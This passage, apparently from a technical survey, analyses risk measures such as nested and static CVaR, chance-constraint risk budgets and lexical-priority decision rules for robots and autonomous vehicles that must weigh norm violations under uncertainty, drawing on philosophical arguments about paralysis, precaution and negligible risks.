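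Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the equivalence between CVaR and expected cost under distorted probabilities to tasks with many steps. This explains the gap between nested CVaR and the CVaR of a total. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of each transition by some factor. For the CVaR of a total at level 0.9, the product of these factors along any one course of events cannot exceed 10. Nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 10 at every step, so over ten steps the adversary can turn a chance of one in ten billion into a certainty.

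The factors also compound when a severe outcome follows only from a chain of unlikely events. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a choice between a certain loss of 4 and a plan that gains 2 nine times out of ten. The plan loses 5 only if four events occur in succession, each with a probability of 0.1, so that loss has a one in ten thousand chance. An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.9 at every step still takes the certain loss of 4.

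Nested CVaR depends on when the agent learns the outcome. If a breach that costs 100 has a probability of 0.01 and the robot learns the outcome all at once, the CVaR at level 0.9 is 10. If a warning light first comes on with probability 0.1, and the breach then follows with probability 0.1, the breach is equally likely overall but the nested CVaR is 100. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with identical distributions of total reward. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. For total cost, nested CVaR therefore lacks law invariance, one of Majumdar and Pavone's six conditions.

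Nested CVaR still has advantages. Its best policy depends only on the current state, which makes the policy easier to compute and store. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) adds that nested CVaR keeps agents out of catastrophic states, while static CVaR favours actions that do better overall. A designer may want nested CVaR where one breach would be irreversible. But level 0.9 then no longer refers to the worst tenth of tasks, and what it does refer to is hard to explain in plain terms.

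### Plans that look wrong midway

Nested CVaR also has the advantage of being time-consistent. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) suggests a simple test: a criterion fails if new information can change the agent's mind about how risky one thing is relative to another.

Static CVaR fails the test. Suppose a plan begins with a fair coin toss. Heads leads to a violation cost of 5 for sure, and tails leads to a 5 per cent chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise no cost. At level 0.9, the CVaR is 5 after either result. Before the toss, the worst tenth of outcomes is made up of a 2.5 per cent chance of a cost of 10 and a 7.5 per cent chance of a cost of 5, so the CVaR is 6.25. If the agent could accept a sure cost of 6 instead, it would reject the plan before the toss but prefer it after the toss, whichever way the coin landed.

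Choices can also reverse, as another of Gagne and Dayan's cases shows. In a version adapted to costs, a delivery robot finds its usual corridor blocked one time in ten. It can then cut through a private office, at a cost of 2, or squeeze past the obstruction, which costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Before setting out, the robot compares the two plans at level 0.9. The worst tenth of deliveries are those with a blocked corridor, and their average cost is 2 if it plans to use the office and 1.3 if it plans to squeeze past, so it plans to squeeze past. When it reaches the obstruction, it applies the same level again. The worst tenth of outcomes from squeezing past now cost 4, while the office still costs 2, so the robot abandons its plan and cuts through the office.

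A robot that keeps recalculating at the same level therefore ends up with the plan it originally scored as worse. This matters because many robots replan constantly. The robot could instead commit to a plan at the start, which Gagne and Dayan point out amounts to changing the level along the way. At the obstruction, the robot is already in its worst tenth, so it should drop from level 0.9 to level 0 and use expected cost. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result that static CVaR becomes time-consistent if the level varies over time, but notes that the right sequence of levels is difficult to derive.

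Gagne and Dayan compare the approaches on a grid where leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2 and falling off the bottom loses 15. Steps to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards. At level 0.82, the committed agent heads right from every square, even beside the drop, where an agent starting afresh at that level would turn back. The agent that recalculates sets off to the right but turns back if it slips, and the nested agent quits at the start.

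The committed agent behaves coherently, but its behaviour may be hard to defend to a person standing near the drop. The many runs in which the agent never came so close justify the risks it takes there, but they don't make a bystander in this run any safer. A designer who cares about the danger at each moment has some reason to accept inconsistency, or to use nested CVaR despite its severity.

### Adding accumulated cost to the state

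An agent can optimise the CVaR of its total violation cost exactly if it keeps a running total of that cost. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the method in 2011, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The formula takes a threshold b and adds the average overshoot above b, multiplied by a factor greater than one. CVaR is the smallest value this sum can take over all choices of b. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise the average overshoot, which it can do with Bellman's equation if each state records the accumulated cost x as well as the robot's position and surroundings. The designer repeats the calculation for different values of b and keeps the policy that gives the lowest sum.

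In the simplest version, the agent pays for the overshoot only at the end of the task. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, spread the charge over the steps instead. A step with violation cost c adds

max(x + c − b, 0) − max(x − b, 0)

to the overshoot. These additions sum to the final overshoot, because each step's closing amount cancels the next step's opening amount. Chávez and Li prove that the resulting best policy needs no randomness and depends on the past only through x.

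The running total can change which action is best even when nothing else differs. Suppose the reserve is 2 and the robot has one step left. It can either commit a violation of cost 1 for sure or take a 0.3 chance of committing one of cost 2.

| Accumulated cost | Average added overshoot, certain violation | Average added overshoot, gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Certain violation |
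| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Gamble |

A robot with a clean record has no reason to avoid a small violation, because its reserve can absorb the cost. Once it has used up the reserve, it behaves like an expected-cost agent for the rest of the task. The first effect is another case of CVaR ignoring costs outside the tail, and giving some weight to expected cost would remove it.

Spreading the charge also helps agents that learn by trial and error, which otherwise receive no signal until the task ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, develop a similar redistribution for tasks of unlimited length. They show that if only bounded value functions are considered, the older equation has a useless solution that is zero everywhere. Their version has a single, correct solution. The running total can take any value in a range, so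 they round it to a grid and prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. One run yields the best policy for every CVaR level. They also warn that most methods for training agents directly on the CVaR of whole episodes search only among policies that ignore the running total, which may not include the best policy.

The same device works for other goals that depend on the whole distribution of totals. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total "stock". They identify which goals an agent can optimise by working backwards with whole distributions instead of averages. They apply the method to CVaR, to keeping quantities near a target and to trading off constraint violations against reward.

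### The risk-level decomposition and its flaw

A running total has no natural upper limit, and for years many researchers considered it impractical to track. Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method starts from a theorem by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy, the CVaR of a total is a weighted average of the CVaRs from each possible next state, where the adversary chooses the weights to make the result as bad as possible. The level of each CVaR in the average depends on these weights. Chow and colleagues added a choice of action to this formula at every step and claimed that the new formula would find the best policy.

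They tested it on a grid with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles. They moved obstacles at random to imitate an inaccurate map and ran 400 trials. A policy that minimised expected cost crashed in more than 120 of them. A policy computed for CVaR at level 0.89 crashed in 5, and the average cost of its successful routes was only about 4 per cent higher. Many later papers adopted the method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles.

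*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the optimality claim was false. In its counterexample, rewritten here as costs, a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Room 2 always costs 90. In room 1, the robot can accept a sure cost of 100 or gamble on a cost of 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. At level 0.5, accepting the sure cost gives a CVaR of 100, and gambling gives 114. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the decomposition gives 96.

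The error comes from the order of the choices. A real robot commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that policy. In the decomposition, the robot picks its action in room 1 after the adversary has set the weights. If the adversary puts all the weight on room 1, the level there falls to 0 and the robot gambles, at an expected cost of only 60. The adversary does best by putting 60 per cent of the weight on room 1, where both actions then score 100, and 40 per cent on room 2, which gives an average of 96. Because the two actions tie, the algorithm may return the gamble.

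A finer grid of risk levels does not help. The decomposition still gives the right CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, and methods that track accumulated cost are unaffected. Chow and colleagues' crash counts are still valid measurements of one policy, but they are not evidence that it was the best. Gagne and Dayan computed their committed agent's route with equations based on the same method, so that route may not be exactly optimal either.

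Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Each action in a policy is correct only under certain assignments of risk levels to later states, and sometimes no single assignment suits all the actions, so the calculated value is better than the policy's true CVaR. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and current risk level is best for every starting risk level. They advise designers to train a separate policy for each level they care about.

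### What agents can compute exactly

Hau and colleagues prove that a risk-level decomposition finds the best policy for VaR, which makes VaR easier than CVaR in this respect. The decomposition works because the risk levels and the actions are both chosen to give the best result, so the order in which they are chosen does not matter.

But a correct equation can still take too long to solve. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) proves that computing VaR exactly is PP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the well-known NP-hard problems. This holds even with two states and one available action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The same result holds for an average of quantiles over a band just below the target. The problem is hard because the number of possible total costs can double with each step. If each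 of 50 steps may or may not add its own distinct cost, there can be about a million billion different totals.

Small whole-number costs avoid this explosion, since 50 steps that cost at most 10 each can only produce totals from 0 to 500. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) gives an exact algorithm for the CVaR of accumulated non-negative weights, whose running time grows with the size of the weights. The algorithm tracks the total only up to a saturation point, beyond which a simple rule suffices. Such methods work poorly when norms have very unequal weights, because the table of running totals becomes very long if, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's example, a dirty floor costs 1 and an injury 40,000.

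*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) finds that, for tasks such as reaching a target or keeping a long-run average low, a CVaR limit on a single quantity adds no computational complexity, but limits on several quantities make the problem NP-hard. An agent with a separate CVaR limit for each norm may therefore face an NP-hard planning problem.

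When the agent must learn the transition probabilities, it also needs data. Chávez and Li's general bound on the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and the square of the steepest slope in the scoring formula. For CVaR that slope is 1 / (1 − α), so moving from expected cost to CVaR at level 0.9 multiplies the bound by 100, and moving from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 again.

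### Splitting a chance constraint into a risk budget

Chance constraints are too lax when a designer applies them separately to each step, as with the household robot's two errands. A 5 per cent limit on each of ten independent steps allows a 40 per cent chance of at least one violation. Nested CVaR has the opposite problem, because it becomes too strict when applied step by step.

To limit the risk of a whole task, the designer can treat the permitted probability as a budget and give each step a share. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) derives the guarantee from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

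P(violation at any step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the shares add up to 5 per cent and every step stays within its share, the task meets the 5 per cent limit, whether or not the steps are independent. With ten equal shares of 0.5 per cent and independent steps, the true risk is at most 4.9 per cent, so the method leaves little of the permitted risk unused. It leaves much more unused if violations tend to occur together. In the extreme case, a robot violates the norm at all ten steps or at none, and equal shares hold the true risk to 0.5 per cent, a tenth of what the designer permitted.

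Equal shares are also wasteful when the danger is uneven. A robot that crosses one busy hall during steps 4 and 5 needs most of its risk budget there and hardly any in the empty corridors on either side. It could assign 2.4 per cent to each step in the hall and 0.025 per cent to each of the other eight. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the division as a resource-allocation problem, in which the planner chooses the shares and the route together to minimise cost.

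One common method adjusts the shares repeatedly. The planner starts with some division, finds the best route and checks which limits constrain it. In *Chance-Constrained Gaussian Mixture Steering to a Terminal Gaussian Distribution* (2024), it then reduces the shares of the limits that do not constrain the route, divides the surplus evenly among those that do, and plans again. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared such adjustment with equal shares in simulation. The true risk was much lower than the allotted risk under equal shares, but closely matched it over the whole route after adjustment.

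A robot that replans during the task must also track the shares it has already used. If it starts every new plan with the full 5 per cent, each plan satisfies the limit but the task as a whole may exceed it.

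## Arguments that strict priorities paralyse an agent under risk

A risk budget makes sense only if the designer permits some risk of a violation, and strict priority seems to permit none. If no number of avoided line crossings can justify hitting a pedestrian, it is hard to see how any number could justify risking it, and a car in traffic always runs that risk. Several philosophers conclude that an agent with strict priorities cannot act sensibly under uncertainty. They write about human morality, but their arguments depend only on how the agent ranks its norms, so they also apply to a machine with the same ranking.

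### Zero tolerance and full tolerance

An absolute rule tells an agent what to do when it knows that an action would breach the rule. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Neither rule covers an action that has only some probability of being a breach. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how a believer in such rules could extend them to uncertain cases.

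Zero tolerance forbids any action with a nonzero probability of violating a norm. Huemer objects that, on the agent's evidence, almost any action has some probability of being almost any kind of action. Whatever a person does today, even staying in bed, might break a promise she made years ago and has forgotten. If the duty to keep promises is absolute, everything she could do is therefore wrong.

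Under full tolerance, the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain (p = 1), and below that a large enough benefit can justify the action. But almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. An agent that was 99.9999 per cent sure its action would kill someone could still go ahead if the benefit were large enough.

Huemer's main example is the criminal trial. A court that demanded certainty of guilt would never convict anyone, so any court that does convict people will sometimes convict the innocent. If each convicted defendant is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, and the errors are independent, a hundred convictions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one innocent person. It seems wrong to set up a system knowing that it will punish innocent people, so Huemer argues that Anscombe's rule threatens to forbid criminal justice altogether. Anscombe's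 defenders could reply that a judge who knows that some of her verdicts are mistaken does not knowingly punish any particular innocent person. But on that reading the rule comes close to full tolerance, and it would not stop the judge from convicting a defendant who was as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The remaining option is to forbid an action only when its probability of violating a norm exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1. Huemer rejects this too, because two risks that are each below the threshold can together exceed it.

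The argument also applies to machines, because many standard models never give an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a car's sensors place a pedestrian 10 metres to one side of its path, and the designer represents the sensor error by a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. The chance that she is in the path is then about 3 in 10⁸⁹, and zero tolerance requires the car to stop. Some models do contain zeros, but often because the designer left out unlikely events, which amounts to ignoring small risks without stating a limit.

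### Ties, neglect and standstill

The word "paralysis" covers three different failures, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

If a designer represents strict priority by giving violations of the top norm an infinite cost, all options that risk violating it tie on expected cost. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a patient who will die without treatment. Any of three medications would cure the disease, but they cause fatal reactions with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should clearly give the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity, so giving any of the medications has the same infinite expected cost as giving nothing. Two deaths also have the same infinite cost as one.

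Some philosophers describe such cases as moral dilemmas in which every option is forbidden. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) argues that the problem is instead permissiveness. An agent that minimises expected cost may take any action if no alternative has a lower expected cost, so when all the actions tie, it may take any of them. The doctor may give the drug that kills one patient in five, and a computer program might choose whichever drug comes first in its list.

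An agent can also rank the medications correctly and still neglect every lower norm. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone. Most people would make the drive, but an agent that gives avoiding deaths strict priority over relieving headaches must stay at home, however many friends have headaches.

Lee-Stronach gives the example of an official who is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles and gives pedestrians' lives strict priority over passengers' satisfaction. On the example's arbitrary figures, if she keeps the present limit, there is a 0.45 chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a harm of 2. If she raises it, they will almost certainly take more care, but carelessness would cause a harm of 1,000. If the probability of carelessness under the higher limit is 0.001, the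 expected harm of raising the limit is 1, against 0.9 for keeping it, so she keeps it. That choice is defensible, but passengers' satisfaction can affect her decision only if the probability is exactly 0.0009, where the two expected harms are equal. At 0.00090001 she must still keep the present limit, however many passengers the higher one would please.

Giving strict priority to a goal has the same effect as giving it to a prohibition. Huemer considers the view that a great work of art is worth more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. Nearly anyone would have a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if a patron paid for their training. If no such chance may be missed, all charitable money should go to art schools.

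The third failure is standstill, which can happen in two ways. In the first, inaction is the safest option in the agent's model. A delivery robot with a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone on each trip, and no chance of doing so in its dock, will never leave the dock if safety has strict priority. The robot neglects its lower norms because inaction is safest, but this result depends on how the designer models inaction. The doctor cannot avoid risk by doing nothing, and a car that stops on a motorway endangers the people behind it.

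An agent also comes to a standstill when a prohibition rules out every available action, as with the forgotten promises. Robots in crowds have frozen for a similar reason. Lee-Stronach proposes comparing the available actions instead of judging each in isolation, as Tummala and Inclezan do for cases where every plan harms someone. For example, someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person with either five or six bullets in the gun should use five, although both choices are wrong. This comparison always leaves at least one option if the agent has a finite list of actions and ranks them consistently.

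### Which criteria cause which failures

In the lorry example, crossing the line has an expected cost of 0.9, and squeezing past has a probability p of a severe violation. Let W be the cost of that violation. An agent that minimises expected cost squeezes past when pW is less than 0.9, so the switch point is

p = 0.9 / W.

No finite W amounts to strict priority, but as W grows, the switch point approaches 0, so any given risk eventually becomes unacceptable. When W is a trillion, the switch point is below one in a trillion.

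The same calculation shows what happens when both actions are risky. Suppose action 1 has a lower probability of the severe violation than action 2 (p₁ < p₂), but a higher expected cost from minor violations (m₁ > m₂). Action 1 has the lower total if p₁W + m₁ < p₂W + m₂, which means that

W > (m₁ − m₂) / (p₂ − p₁).

A large enough W satisfies this condition however small the difference between p₁ and p₂. As W grows, the ranking therefore approaches one that compares the probabilities of the severe violation first and considers minor violations only if those probabilities are equal. For example, an agent following this ranking would commit 500 minor violations to reduce the risk of a death from 100 in a billion to 99 in a billion. Strict priority over expected costs thus makes the agent neglect minor violations whenever the probabilities of the severe violation differ. Setting W to infinity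 instead produces ties, because every nonzero probability of the severe violation then has the same infinite expected cost.

The other criteria fail in different ways. The table gives scores for Smith's medications, counting a death as 1 except in the infinite-cost column.

| Risk of death | Expected cost, death infinite | Worst case | Expected cost | CVaR, level 0.95 | VaR, level 0.95 | Threshold, ε = 0.001 |
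|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no treatment) | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | ∞ | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | ∞ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | ∞ | 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000002 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case criterion ranks all options with the same worst outcome equally, even when that outcome has a finite cost. If crossing the line carries a remote chance of hitting an oncoming motorcyclist, at the same cost as hitting someone behind the lorry, the criterion gives the car no basis for choosing between the two manoeuvres. If one option carries no such chance, the criterion selects it regardless of the minor violations it involves, so it can also lead the car to neglect minor norms.

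CVaR distinguishes between the two safer medications, but it gives the same score to the one that kills a fifth of patients and to no treatment, because the worst twentieth of outcomes are all deaths in both cases. It does not prevent neglect either. Any positive probability of a death raises the score, so a headache still cannot justify the drive to the pharmacy. In the lorry example, CVaR at level 0.95 has a switch point of 0.05 / W, which also approaches 0 as W grows.

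If a severe violation either happens or does not, its score under each of these criteria depends only on its probability. Under strict priority, lower norms matter only when two options have equal scores on the top norm. For a headache to count against a remote risk of death, that risk must therefore score zero, the same as no risk. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case never give a positive risk a score of zero. VaR and the threshold rule give one to small enough risks, although VaR also treats the 0.01 medication as if it were as safe as the 0.00000001 one. A designer could instead treat nearly equal scores as ties. Either way, the agent ignores small risks or small differences in risk, which needs its own justification.

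### Comparing one level at a time

Strict priority can also be represented without infinite costs. Smith adopts Lee-Stronach's version, which gives each outcome a list of numbers, one for each level of priority. Written as costs, a death is (1, 0) and a headache is (0, 1). The agent averages each position separately, compares options by the first average, and uses the second only to break ties.

This removes the ties. The medications score (0.2, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0.00000001, 0), and withholding treatment scores (1, 0), so the doctor gives the safest drug. Two deaths score (2, 0), which is worse than one. But the drive to the pharmacy scores (0.00000001, 0) and the untreated headache (0, 1), so the friend still goes without painkillers. Even a billion headaches would not justify the drive, because they change only the second number.

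Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a rule of this kind meets a set of conditions that critics of absolute rules appear to accept. One condition is that some actions must be permissible despite a positive probability of breaking an absolute constraint. But the rule can meet that condition just by permitting the least risky medication when all of them are risky. An agent following it need never accept an avoidable risk to a top norm for the sake of a lower one, though people accept such risks when they drive to the pharmacy. The proof therefore answers the charge that absolute rules give no guidance, but not the charge of neglect. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the rule lets the slightest prospect of doing right outweigh any amount of good, and defends this by arguing that the value of doing good may depend on not wronging anyone. If torturing a child made others happy, for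 example, their happiness would have little or no moral value. That is plausible when the torture is certain, but it is harder to believe that a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of an accident cancels the value of curing a headache.

The disagreement is over continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. In the case of the drive, it implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for a painkiller. Comparing costs level by level violates continuity but keeps the other standard axioms. Smith thinks continuity is open to doubt, since many people believe that nobody should risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, however small the risk. But these people also accept a small risk of death when they drive to a pharmacy. Smith treats that as a separate problem and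 proposes that the agent ignore sufficiently remote risks of death.

### Bounded costs and finite weights

Another way to stop headaches from outweighing a life is to make each additional headache count for less. Smith mentions the possibility that one headache has a cost of 1, two have a total cost of 1½, three 1¾, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if a death costs 2, no number of headaches is as bad as one death. Because all costs are finite, the agent can minimise expected cost without remote risks deciding everything.

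The method can overcorrect, however. On Smith's illustrative figures, preventing a single headache would justify any risk of death below 50 per cent. A designer can avoid this by giving a death more weight, but must then decide how high the total weight of minor violations may go. If that limit is B and the weight of a death is W, avoiding minor violations, however many, can never justify a risk of death of B / W or more. If B equals W, avoiding enough minor violations justifies any risk short of certainty, which is Huemer's full tolerance. If B is a thousandth of W, avoiding them never justifies a risk of one in a thousand or more.

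This is a workable compromise, but it makes the weight of a violation depend on how many others there are. Smith objects that it places different values on the wellbeing of different people. It also weakens an agent's incentive to comply with norms. If each repeat counts half as much as the one before, the eleventh line crossing counts less than a thousandth as much as the first, so a car that has already crossed ten times has very little reason not to cross again.

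Huemer prefers to give up strict priority. If a breach that is sure to happen has weight W, a breach with probability p has weight p × W. W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh a sure breach. This expected-cost criterion avoids all three failures, provided the designer does not set W so high that remote risks dominate again.

The drawback, as with raising the cost of a collision in the lorry example, is that W also fixes how the agent trades off breaches that are certain to happen. A car will accept a one-in-a-million risk of a death rather than commit a certain minor violation with a cost of 1 only if W is below a million, which makes a million minor violations worse than a certain death. No single car will face that choice, but a manufacturer might. If a million cars each accept that risk once, they avoid a million minor violations and cause one death on average,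 so anyone who lets each car take the risk accepts this rate of exchange for the whole fleet. A defender of strict priority can insist that spreading a small risk of death over many people is morally different from causing a death that the manufacturer knows will happen to a particular person. But that distinction is about how risk is distributed among people, and it doesn't follow from ranking deaths above minor violations.

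### Prohibitions on intentions

Perhaps zero tolerance is acceptable if the rule covers something the agent can be certain about. Under the doctrine of double effect, intending to harm an innocent person is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. An absolute version of the doctrine forbids a pilot from ever aiming at civilians, but allows him to attack a military target for a great enough benefit, even if some civilians are likely to die. The pilot presumably knows what he is aiming at, though he may not know who will die.

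Huemer doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions, since they might have unconscious ones. A rule restricted to conscious intentions would avoid that difficulty, and a designer may find it even easier to check whether a planning program's steps toward its goal include harming a person. A harder problem is uncertainty about whether that person is innocent. If the agent intends to harm someone who has a probability p of being innocent, the rule must again apply at every p above 0, only at 1, or above some threshold. A security robot that detains a suspected intruder faces this uncertainty even if its program is transparent.

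A defender could narrow the rule to cases in which harming an *innocent* person is part of the aim. Huemer replies with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could say that he did not care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that the plan would have worked just as well if they were all soldiers. Supporters of the doctrine cannot accept this excuse, because they regard the bombing as a standard example of what the doctrine forbids. If they answer that the pilot had good reason to believe the victims were innocent, they must specify how probable the victims' innocence has to be.

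A ban on intended harm would leave most of the problem unsolved for autonomous vehicles. A car that hits someone who steps out from behind a lorry intends no harm, so the ban doesn't help it decide how much room to leave.

### Extreme caution as a precaution

Some philosophers accept that remote risks should override everything else when the possible outcome is catastrophic. They appeal to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives its basic idea as "better safe than sorry". The principle is partly a response to cases such as asbestos, where people disregarded the danger because it had not been scientifically proven, until it was too late to prevent severe harm.

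Bartha, DesRoches and Steel have turned the precautionary principle into a strict priority rule, which Stefánsson (2024) sets out and criticises in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Each outcome has one score for whether a catastrophe occurs and another for ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses the ordinary score only to break ties. The rule is unusually strict. Most defenders of precaution as a decision rule accept some trade-offs with ordinary goods to avoid the charge of absolutism, as Stefánsson notes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. Steel and Bartha extend the approach to dividing resources among several catastrophic risks in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

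The case for the strict version is largely practical. When nobody can estimate the probabilities or the harm precisely, calculating expected cost may be futile, and a simple priority may lead to better decisions even if it misstates what is ultimately valuable. Stefánsson grants that such a priority may do better in some extremely important decisions.

The rule is less plausible when the difference in risk is tiny. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, began operating in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Its operator, CERN, concluded that there was no danger. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be certain it was safe. If the critics' arguments deserved any weight, the strict rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits. This holds even if humanity might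 also die out without the collider, because the rule still favours the option with the lower probability of extinction.

A strict priority on avoiding catastrophe raises a further problem when catastrophes come in degrees. Suppose a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe but x − 1 as an ordinary harm. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1 patients, and that the economic gain justifies not imposing one. Then an unreliable expert predicts x. If there is any chance that he is right, the strict priority implies that no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the two predictions differ by a single patient.

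Making the boundary vague does not solve this. In a series of policies, each could add one patient and enough economic gain to make it preferable to the one before. If the last policy leads to a clear catastrophe, the first is preferable to the last, so the government's preferences form a cycle. The government could break the cycle by declaring that somewhere along the series neither of two neighbouring policies is permissible, but if those are the only two available, it again has no permissible option. A designer who gives serious injuries strict priority over minor ones would face the same difficulty in deciding where serious injuries begin.

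Stefánsson concedes that these problems depend partly on unrealistically exact predictions, but this is less reassuring when the agent is a machine. A committee that cannot distinguish a risk of 1.00 in a million from 1.01 will probably treat the two as equal and turn to other considerations, whereas a planning program with the same priorities will usually compare its estimates to many decimal places and act on a difference that may be only noise.

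Where the strict rule ranks options sensibly, a large finite weight can rank them the same way. If the options differ in their risk of catastrophe by at least one in ten thousand, and in their ordinary costs by no more than 100, the inequality for W shows that any weight above a million produces exactly the strict ranking. When the risks differ by only one in a billion, a weight of about a million leaves the ranking to ordinary costs unless those are nearly equal. However, the designer must choose the weight, and supporters of the strict rule see avoiding that choice as one of the rule's advantages.

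## Arguments about ignoring negligible probabilities

A designer can keep strict priority without choosing such a weight by letting the agent ignore very small risks of breaking the top norm. Suppose the agent treats probabilities below 0.00000002 as negligible. Driving to the pharmacy carries a 0.00000001 risk of a death, which the agent ignores, so the drive scores (0, 0). Leaving the headache untreated scores (0, 1), so the agent can fetch the painkillers. A certain death still outweighs any number of headaches. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, worked out this combination of ranked costs and a threshold, and Smith builds on it. The combination is the main proposed remedy for paralysis and neglect. Comparing costs level by level already removes the third failure, standstill caused by ties.

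Agents that minimise expected cost may need a threshold too. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith imagines a stranger who demands someone's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he doesn't get it. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is genuine, and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet has an expected cost of several deaths. Anyone could control an agent that reasons this way by describing a large enough disaster.

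### Four kinds of limit

The simplest version drops unlikely outcomes one at a time, as the threshold rule did for the parked lorry.

A cap on the probability of violation applies to each action as a whole. The agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways an action could break the top norm and compares the total with the cap. This is the threshold option that Huemer rejects, and engineers call it a chance constraint.

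*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) instead limits the expected violation cost, which depends on severity as well as probability. In Barrington's example, killing someone has a violation cost of 10 million, breaking a promise has a cost of 10,000, and the limit is 1,000. The agent may therefore accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing two, or a 1 in 10 risk of breaking a promise. Under this method, called Filtered Maximization, the agent picks the action within the limit that has the highest overall expected value, counting the remaining risks of violation.

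Planning researchers use slack, which treats near-ties on the top norm as ties. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib added it to lexicographic Markov decision processes in 2015. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it for whole policies. The agent first keeps every policy within ε₁ of the best score on the first objective. Of these, it keeps the ones within ε₂ of the best score on the second objective, and so on down the list. With a slack of one in a million, an agent no longer commits 500 minor violations to cut the risk of a death by one in a billion.

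| Method | What the agent compares with the limit | If every option is too risky |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping unlikely outcomes | The probability of each outcome | The risks count in full |
| Capping the probability of violation | The total probability of breaking the norm | No option is permissible |
| Limiting expected violation cost | Each cost times its probability, added up | No option is permissible |
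| Slack | The gap between an option's score and the best score | The safest options remain |

Slack always leaves an agent at least one permitted option, because it limits only how much riskier the agent's choice can be than the safest one. But this means the agent still proceeds when even the safest choice is dangerous.

Treating small differences in risk as ties also makes the agent's choice depend on options it does not take. Suppose the slack is 0.001. Route A has a 0.0015 risk of a severe violation and no minor ones, and route B has a 0.0008 risk and five minor violations. The risks differ by 0.0007, so the agent treats them as tied and takes A, which has fewer minor violations. Now add route C, which has no risk of a severe violation but involves 100 minor ones. A's risk is now 0.0015 above that of the safest route, so A is ruled out. B is within the slack and has fewer minor violations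 than C, so the agent takes B. This breaks an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency, which requires an option that is permissible in a larger set to stay permissible in any smaller set that contains it. B is permissible only when C is available. An inspector therefore cannot tell which of two routes the car will take without knowing what other routes are available.

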